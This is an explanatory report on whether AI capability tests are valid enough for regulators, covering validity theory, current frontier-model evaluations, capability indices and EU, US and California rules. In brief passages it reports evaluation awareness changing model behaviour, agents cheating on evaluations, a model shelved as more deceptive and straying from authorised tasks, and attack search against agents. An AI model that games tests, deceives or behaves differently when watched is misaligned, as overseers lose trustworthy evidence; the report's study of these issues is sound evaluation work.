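# Should tests of AI capability be validated and standardised before regulators rely on them?

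## What it means to validate a test of AI capability

A capability assessment is a judgement, based on test results and other evidence, about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Regulators increasingly need these assessments because some laws impose extra duties for models above a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a rule or safeguard begins to apply. These are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of the evidence about them comes from third-party evaluators, organisations that test a model but are neither its developer nor the regulator.

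Validating a test means gathering evidence that its scores support the conclusions people draw from them and the uses they make of those conclusions. Audits have found that many AI benchmarks lack this evidence. Regulators can therefore either rely on the tests they have or wait until someone has validated them and settled on a common way of running them.

A hypothetical rule requires additional safeguards for any model that reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. A third-party evaluator reports that a model solved 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and concludes that the model "reasons at expert level". To decide from this result whether the rule applies, the regulator must rely on inferences from the tasks to a score, from that score to an ability, and from that ability to a decision. The olympiad score comes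 from a worked example in *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which applies the theory of validity from psychological testing to AI.

### From task to decision

An evaluation is the whole test procedure, including the tasks, software, settings, scoring and interpretation. It is often built around a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. A harness is the software that presents the tasks to the model, gives it tools and collects its answers. Evaluators differ in elicitation, the effort they make to get a model's best performance.

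A model's score depends on the conditions of the test. Fifteen correct answers could come from one attempt at each problem or from the best of fifty, and the model may or may not have had a program for doing algebra. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the model's version, means of access, settings, tools and computing budget as part of the description of what an evaluator tested. If a report leaves these out, the regulator cannot tell exactly what the score applies to.

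The scoring rule can also count a task as completed when it wasn't. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a benchmark of airline-booking tasks on which programs that did nothing passed 38% of the time. Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes a model look less able than it is. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may have the same effect if the model then behaves differently.

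Errors compound when an evaluation has several stages. In many tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions), one program writes the tasks, another plays the customer and a third judges the outcome. Caban writes $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ for the share of valid signal that survives each stage, and proposes that

$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3.$$

Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% would then leave at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, of the signal, so a procedure could be poor even if each of its parts were tolerable. Caban offers the formula as a heuristic and could not quantify the judging stage for any benchmark examined, so a regulator cannot yet calculate it for a real test.

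Now suppose the score of 15 out of 20 is sound. Salaudeen and colleagues compare two conclusions someone might draw from it. The first is that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. They call this a criterion, because a tester can measure it directly by collecting the questions and counting the right answers. The second is that the model has reached expert-level mathematical reasoning. This is a construct, an ability that testers want to measure but can only infer from proxies.

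The second inference goes much further than the first, so it needs stronger evidence. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), points to common sense, adaptability and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) as parts of expert reasoning that a set of olympiad problems does not test. The model may still have the ability, and other evidence, such as original research results, may show it, but the olympiad score alone does not.

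Even when an AI system has the ability a test measures, a decision based on that ability may not be justified. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an employer whose software forecasts how long applicants will stay in a job. The employer reads a low forecast as a lack of diligence and rejects the applicant. The forecast may be accurate, but it does not measure diligence, and measuring diligence would not by itself justify the rejection. Similarly, expert mathematical reasoning matters to the regulator only because of what it might lead to, perhaps the breaking of encryption, and someone has to show that connection. Someone also has to set the threshold, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that a badly placed one can produce bad decisions even when the property is measured perfectly.

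A regulator will usually assemble this chain from separate studies, which creates a difficulty of its own. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for each link does not add up to good evidence for the whole. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences and "Warr" means that the evidence for an inference is sufficient, then

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1).$$

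The last term means making the first inference and then the second. A study of a bare model answering legal questions and a study of memos that lawyers have reviewed may both concern "legal reasoning" but have no object in common, so the result of one is not a premise for the other. Reynolds gives a real case of a skipped step. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucination (invented facts or citations) because of how the tools were built. Researchers later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

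A mistake anywhere along the chain can lead to false security about unsafe systems or needless restrictions on safe ones, both of which the Stanford brief warns about.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a chapter in a handbook for the testing profession, describes reliability as the consistency of scores when testers repeat a procedure. If the olympiad model solves 15 problems on Monday and 9 on Tuesday under the same conditions, the test has low reliability. AI models are prone to such variation because the same input can lead to different outputs, as Weidinger, Raji and colleagues point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025). The people or programs that mark the answers can also be inconsistent.

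Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. The definition follows AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations have published jointly since 1966. The vocabulary is a little older. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out four types of validation, two of which (predictive and concurrent) they grouped together because both compare a test with an outside criterion. Salaudeen and colleagues work with five kinds:

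| Kind of validity | What the evidence should show | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks cover the relevant ground | A test of "help with chemistry" includes planning an experiment as well as recalling facts |
| Criterion | Scores agree with, or predict, a trusted outside measure | Models with higher coding scores fix more real software faults |
| Construct | Scores reflect the named ability and not some other one | A reasoning score holds up when testers reword familiar problems |
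| External | The result carries over to other settings | A model that answers examiners' medical questions does as well with patients' own |
| Consequential | Using the scores has the effects that people intended | A rule built on olympiad scores does not push developers to neglect other kinds of reasoning |

Construct validity takes the most work to establish, and Salaudeen and colleagues divide it further. Scores should correlate with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) but not with measures of abilities that ought to be distinct (discriminant validity). The parts of the test should also relate to each other as a theory of the ability predicts (structural validity). A single correlation is not enough to show what a test measures. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychological test whose scores correlate with sweating palms in students who have just heard that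 they failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that its scores correlate with ratings of tenseness and have almost no relation to vocational aims, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend.

Criterion evidence is easier to interpret, if a good criterion exists. For dangerous abilities, one candidate is an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much access to a model improves people's performance of a task. If benchmark scores predicted the results of such experiments, a regulator could use the benchmark without any theory of what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues accept this approach, following earlier measurement theorists who held that a test that predicts well may be valid for that purpose even while its construct is disputed. The criterion also needs to be checked, because it can be as faulty as the test.

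A test can be highly reliable and still invalid. In the simplest case, the answer key is wrong, so every run marks the same correct answers as errors and the scores agree perfectly. Caban describes a less obvious case, in which evaluations replace human customers with simulated ones, who ask more questions and are politer than real people. Several judges may agree completely about how well the model handled such a conversation, but their agreement is no evidence of how well it would handle real customers, because the conversation was unlike any it would have in use.

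Reliability still matters, because scores that vary at random cannot support any firm conclusion. Pursuing it for its own sake, though, can make a test less valid. Multiple-choice questions give steadier scores than long, open-ended projects that experts mark, but the projects may come much closer to measuring the ability a regulator cares about.

### Why validity belongs to a use

Validity is a property of the inferences drawn from a test's scores, though people often speak of a "valid benchmark". The same scores can support one inference but not another. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote in a passage that Salaudeen and colleagues quote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

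GPQA is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with doctorates answer only about 65% of them correctly. In the Stanford brief, Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that the same high score might support. They find that the benchmark mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across scientific fields needs more evidence, for instance from medicine and engineering and from questions without ready-made options. They find the claim that the model has general reasoning ability largely unsupported. They call these ratings subjective, and the underlying paper uses only evidence published by GPQA's creators, so later studies could change the ratings.

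Regulators therefore need to know a test's context of use, meaning the specific decision and conditions for which it has been validated. Good evidence that a benchmark helps people choose between two customer-service products does not show that it can help a regulator decide which models need safeguards against misuse. However, Salaudeen and colleagues object to discarding imperfect measurements, because a score too weak to support a broad claim may be good evidence for a narrow one.

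Some theorists disagree that validity depends on use and would separate what a score means from what anyone should do with it. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that their own view is not universal. The disagreement is mostly about what the word "validity" should cover. Either way, the regulator in the olympiad case needs evidence that the score reflects expert reasoning, and separate evidence that expert reasoning is a sensible trigger for the rule.

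### Validation, standardisation and accreditation

Calls for "better testing" often treat validation, standardisation and accreditation as one demand, although a regulator could meet each separately. Standardisation means fixing how a test is run, scored and reported so that different testers' results can be compared. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to carry out specified tests.

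Suppose two accredited laboratories run the olympiad test with the same harness, number of attempts and marking scheme, and both report 75%. The regulator has good reason to believe the figure and can compare it with figures for other models. But the laboratories have supplied no evidence that a model scoring 75% reasons like an expert. If the marking scheme is flawed, every laboratory that follows the standard will repeat the flaw.

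A test can also be validated without being standardised. A research team might show in one careful study that a score predicts an outcome, but document the procedure so poorly that nobody else could repeat it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), holds that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. It is not necessary partly because a prompt that brings out the best in one model may confuse another, so identical instructions can produce an unfair comparison.

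Which of these a regulator needs depends on the problem. If two competent evaluators get different scores for the same model, they need a common procedure. If testers are careless or not independent, the regulator needs accreditation. If everyone agrees on the score but nobody knows what follows from it, only validation can establish that. Documentation helps in every case, and Carro and colleagues consider it especially important for third-party evaluations, whose results policymakers may need to scrutinise.

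### Why reasoning is hard to test

A reasoning evaluation is meant to show how well a model works through multi-step problems, not only what it recalls. Such evaluations are among the harder ones to validate, partly because people disagree about what reasoning is. Scientific, medical and mathematical reasoning may be one ability or several. To settle this, psychologists would use a nomological network, a map of how constructs relate to one another and to things testers can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI testing lacks an explicit map of this kind. Weidinger and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to developers designing AI systems for open-ended use, which makes it hard to say precisely what a test should measure and leads to vague targets such as "general intelligence".

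Mukundan and colleagues use the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and ophthalmologists can provide reference diagnoses, whereas reasoning has no agreed equivalent of any of these.

Researchers can measure a construct that is still disputed. Cronbach and Meehl recall that the idea of temperature began with how hot or cold objects felt. Mercury thermometers roughly agreed with touch but gave more regular results, with samples of the same material melting at nearly the same reading. Physicists later developed a theory that explained why, and touch was no longer the criterion. AI tests could improve in a similar way, but a benchmark's results would need to show similar regularities before people had reason to trust it as they trust the thermometer.

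A more immediate problem is that a model can appear to reason when it is recalling what it has learned. If its training data contains test questions or answers, which is known as contamination, it can reproduce a solution that it could not have worked out. Even without contamination, a model may know a standard method for a familiar type of problem. Salaudeen and colleagues find it uncertain whether GPQA scores reflect scientific reasoning or specialised knowledge and memorisation. The benchmark's creators tried to separate these by testing people who had access to Google, but those people had a time limit, which makes the comparison with AI systems less clear.

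More questions of the same sort will not resolve the doubt. Mukundan and colleagues give a general argument that applies here. Let $o$ be everything the tester observes, in this case the model's answers, and let $z$ be the hidden fact of whether it reasoned or recalled. Any theory that links the two, written $q(z \mid o)$, gives

$$p_q(o, z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o).$$

Summing over the possible values of $z$ gives the same $p(o)$ under either theory. A theory that the model always reasons and a theory that it always recalls can therefore fit the answers equally well, and more answers from the same source cannot show which is right. Telling them apart requires a different kind of evidence or a defensible assumption. For example, testers might write new problems after the model's training has ended, or change a known problem so that the memorised solution fails, because the two theories predict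 different scores on such problems.

Models can also reach right answers for wrong reasons. Mukundan and colleagues cite language tests in which quirks in how annotators wrote the items gave away the answer. Splitting such a dataset at random into training and test portions does not reveal the problem, because both portions contain the same quirks. An olympiad problem whose answer is a small whole number has a similar weakness if the evaluator marks only the final answer, since a model can guess the pattern from a few cases without finding a proof. Marking the full argument guards against this, but it requires more judgement and so probably makes the scoring somewhat less reliable.

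How much it matters how a model reaches its answers depends on the claim its score is used to support. If a rule concerns what a model can get done, a shortcut that works on every problem is as good as reasoning. But shortcuts seldom work on every problem, and a model that relies on one may do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. A regulator who read the model's score as "expert level" could not tell this from the score.

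## How developers and government institutes assess frontier models today

Developers test their own frontier models before release and publish much of the evidence in a document called a system card. Government institutes and third-party evaluators run further tests, usually with access the developer has agreed to give.

On 9 November 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic tests, among other dangers, whether the model might help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon.

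### One biological threshold, step by step

Anthropic starts from two threat scenarios, each with its own capability threshold. In the first, a person with a basic technical background makes a known weapon. In the second, a well-resourced team tries to develop a new kind of weapon, but a shortage of rare experts holds it back. In the system card for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the first threshold, CB-1, because it could meaningfully help the person with basic training. It had not reached the second, CB-2, in Anthropic's judgment, which would mean "functionally replacing rare expert talent". The main open question in biology for Mythos 5.2 was therefore whether it reached CB-2.

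Every step so far rests on judgement. Anthropic has to decide how an attacker would work and what would stop them, and "functionally replacing" an expert has no numerical definition. The criteria can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so verdicts from the spring and autumn may not be based on quite the same test.

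Automated tests produce numerical scores. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced one for CB-2 in which the model designs RNA sequences. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, has a broader collection for GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship since November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests relevant to its "High" level from those relevant to the more severe "Critical" level. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights some new tests. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results for this test from seven academics. Using unpublished results is a good defence against contamination, but 21 are too few to distinguish two similar models very well. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for prediction problems in computational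 biology and receives separate scores for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory. A good score on either would be some evidence of scientific ability, but would fall far short of showing that the model could stand in for a weapons expert.

Anthropic's trials with human experts come closer to the scenario. Teams had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on a project about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, and graders then marked their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage project and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth project said they could not have finished in the time without the model. But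 no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

These figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, not measurements of uplift. Participants and graders may both misjudge that, and the participants had just spent two working days relying on the model. An uplift study would avoid this problem. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for the simpler threat scenario, in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps towards a weapon. Such a study is harder to run with experts, because the experts a CB-2 trial needs are by definition rare.

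How well testers elicit a model's abilities affects all of these results. Anthropic's teams reported significant operational problems, some caused by the product and its tools rather than the model, so the trial may have understated what a better-equipped team could do. A model's safeguards can also hide its abilities, because a refusal counts as a failure. To avoid this, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with no biological safeguards, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. This schedule allowed time to run existing benchmarks, but hardly enough for a new trial with human participants.

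Evaluation awareness may also distort test results. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, a judge connected the model's internal awareness of being tested with a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits look for bad behaviour and do not measure biological skill, so the 43% figure does not apply directly to the CB-2 tests, but it makes it harder to assume that a model always tries its best.

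Finally, someone at Anthropic has to turn all this into a yes or a no. The company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. It had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on 5.2, but complains that nobody outside can tell what result would have changed it:

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Judgement about attackers |
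| Capability threshold | A verbal definition |
| Automated tests | Scores |
| Expert trials | Grades and estimates, which are judgements expressed as numbers |
| Elicitation | Judgement about whether the model did its best |
| Verdict | Judgement, with no published score that would trigger CB-2 |

He worries that each model will do modestly better than the last and that the method won't catch the one that finally matters. A fixed trigger would address this, but it would need a score known to show that a model can replace an expert. No such score exists yet, and an arbitrary number could easily be worse than a careful judgement.

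A developer's verdict also depends on how it treats uncertainty. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks is the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. In 2026, on the basis of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Both versions of GPT-6.2 now have the Critical rating, while earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were rated High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the GPT-6.2 versions' rating for biology and chemistry as High. A developer could describe much the same evidence as "we cannot rule it out" or as "we judge that it falls short, with some uncertainty", but only the first wording puts the model over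 the threshold. A regulator that relies on developers' verdicts would need to know how each developer handled such uncertainty.

### What the government institutes test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's testing centre. Federal documents have abbreviated its name as CAISSI since autumn 2026. In a March 2026 overview, NIST (2026) divides CAISI's evaluations into four groups. Automated tests cover general capabilities in software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics. National-security evaluations cover cyberattack, chemistry and biology abilities that have both civilian and military uses. The other two groups are tests of how well AI agents resist attack and what CAISI calls "rapid-fire" evaluations of new Chinese models.

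For its national-security work, CAISI leads a taskforce called TRAINS, with members from the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. These members bring knowledge, some of it presumably secret, that no private evaluator has. The reasoning and mathematics tests instead help CAISI follow competition between American and Chinese developers, and the overview does not link scores on them to any safeguard or restriction.

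CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers. In March, NIST counted three memoranda with frontier laboratories. Such memoranda give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release, and waive the terms of service so that its staff can try to break the safeguards. They also provide for confidential sharing of results, to help the developer improve its safeguards and help CAISI improve its methods. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also exchanges benchmarks and data with METR, RAND, SecureBio and other research organisations under a separate type of agreement.

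Confidentiality helps explain why public reports cover some models in more detail than others. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. Since then CAISI's most detailed public reports have mostly concerned Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025, for example, it compared three models from China's DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

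Some of CAISI's published research also bears on whether test scores can be trusted. It has reported on how AI agents cheat in standardised evaluations to score higher. It has also built a system that searches for attacks on an agent and improves them by an evolutionary method, keeping the ones that work, because, according to NIST, security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model would hold up against an attacker who adapts.

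The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science department, also tests models before and after release through voluntary arrangements with developers. Its tests cover chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomy and the strength of safeguards. It publishes trends combined across models, sometimes without naming the models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

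Other UK AISI results are published only by the developers whose models it tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and of how well overseers can monitor it. The card also includes an alignment test by Apollo Research, a British evaluator. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on UK AISI's testing.

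### Indices and the time horizon

Policymakers also cite general measures of capability, which outside organisations calculate for many models at once. The simplest is an average of benchmark scores, such as the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Version 4.0, from January 2026, used ten benchmarks in four equally weighted groups (agents, coding, general abilities and scientific reasoning). When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported index scores of 61.2 for that model and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. In mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

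Artificial Analysis ran some models more than ten times and estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than one percentage point either way. This interval covers only the variation between repeated runs. A different choice of benchmarks or weights could well reverse the order of two models a few points apart.

Averages have another weakness, which is that every model must take every test. The research group Epoch AI avoids this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, it borrows item response theory from educational testing, which can compare pupils who sat different exams as long as the exams overlap enough. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

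$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best fit all the known scores, so it can rate a model with scores on only some of the benchmarks. It fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has an index value of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about a third as wide as the distance between the two reference models.

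Anthropic began using its own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks, in the safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The index also supports claims about the speed of progress: Epoch AI finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures.

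Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that such comparisons can support strong conclusions. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI capability has units that are known to be equal in this way. A ten-point gain on the ECI always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but the step from 130 to 140 may not equal the step from 140 to 150 in terms of what the models can do in the world. This objection applies less to rankings than to claims about rates. A regulator could still use the index to identify the most capable current models, but would have trouble defending a rule that applied to any ten-point jump.

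METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, tried to find a unit with a more obvious meaning. Its time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of success is roughly

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

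where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of eight hours does not work for eight hours, and may finish such a task in minutes. It also fails half of them. If $\beta$ were 1, it would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person two hours, which for some decisions is the more relevant figure.

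The measure becomes imprecise when models can do nearly all the tasks. In February 2026 METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The upper end is so high because few tasks were long enough for the model to fail reliably. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It would have needed more hard tasks, and people have to spend days or weeks on each one to measure how long it takes a human.

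METR has since relied on other evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR (2026) concluded that the next model, Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, which METR then approved.

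Four days before that summary, METR published a fuller study of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports its estimate as a factor of about 1.9, potentially up to 3, and disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the related threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so others will find it hard to settle that dispute. This kind of assessment probably comes closer than any benchmark to the question a regulator cares about, but it is much harder for anyone else to repeat.

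### Compute and pretraining loss

Some researchers prefer to measure what goes into making a model rather than how it performs on tests. They usually measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a developer can count without choosing tasks or worrying about elicitation. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives figures that weaken the case for using compute as a guide to capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, a threshold in some AI laws, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still calls compute "perhaps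 the most important resource" for AI research.

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who in November had published his company's record of another quantity, pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. People often express loss as perplexity, which is $e^{\text{loss}}$ when the loss uses natural logarithms. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that each laboratory not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

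Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable. Loss also does not show whether a model is better at poetry or at virology. It might help in deciding when to examine a model more closely, but deciding what to do would still require the other tests.

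Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three more measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company.

### What companies do with the findings

In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined whether outside tests change anything. They gathered 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard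 under the developers' own published frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, Casper and his colleagues looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found none for 154 findings, or 86%. They could document some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

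The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies failed to respond, since many fixes are never made public or are published without credit. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which came after the study period, shows how this can happen. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The study's rules would count this as no response unless OpenAI itself has documented the change and credited SecureBio. Still, a regulator that cannot demand more information has only the public record, which for most serious findings does not show whether anyone fixed the problem.

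A developer's own tests can have a larger effect. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Giving up a flagship release over these results in a competitive market is good evidence that OpenAI takes at least some of its tests seriously.

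Those tests examined the model's behaviour, not its capability. Crossing a capability threshold has had a milder effect at OpenAI, which released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol despite their Critical rating for cybersecurity.

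## What the law makes depend on capability tests

OpenAI set the thresholds that GPT-6.2 Astra crossed and decided what should follow. Governments attach consequences to capability tests too. In the European Union (EU), a test can help bring a model under stricter rules or support an order to withdraw it. In the United States, the federal government is meant to use a secret test to decide which models it examines before release. California makes developers publish how they assess dangerous capabilities. None of these laws and orders, as published, requires evidence that the test is valid for the decision that depends on it.

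| Rule | What depends on a test | Who tests | What the rule demands of the test | How a developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Whether a model counts as a systemic risk | The Commission or the developer | "Appropriate" tools and methods | Argue against the classification, or request a reassessment |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Which risks the developer has to reduce | The developer | Standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools | Defend its own test if the Commission challenges it |
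| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Whether the Commission has grounds for orders or fines | The Commission or experts it appoints | Nothing specific about the method | Challenge the experts, reply to findings, go to court |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Whether the government seeks early access to a model | Federal agencies, with the final decision at the National Security Agency | Classified | The order provides no procedure |
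| California SB 53 | Whether a model crosses the developer's own threshold | The developer | A published description of the approach | Defend itself in court if the state sues |

### How the EU decides which models need extra oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The article calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" to establish this, but does not define what makes a benchmark appropriate.

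Benchmarks are usually unnecessary, because the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. Benchmarks matter more for models below the threshold, which the Commission can designate on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

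Annex XIII to the Act lists seven criteria for these designations. One is the model's results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. The others are the model's size, its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its reach among businesses and its number of individual users. The annex does not name any benchmarks, set a passing score or assign weights to the criteria.

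Under the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, a tester only has to show that a model is about as capable as the leading ones, so a ranking such as the Epoch Capabilities Index might be enough. The Act itself, rather than the test, links that level of capability to systemic risk. This link is the legislators' judgement and may be sensible, but a high average score on coding and mathematics provides little direct evidence for it.

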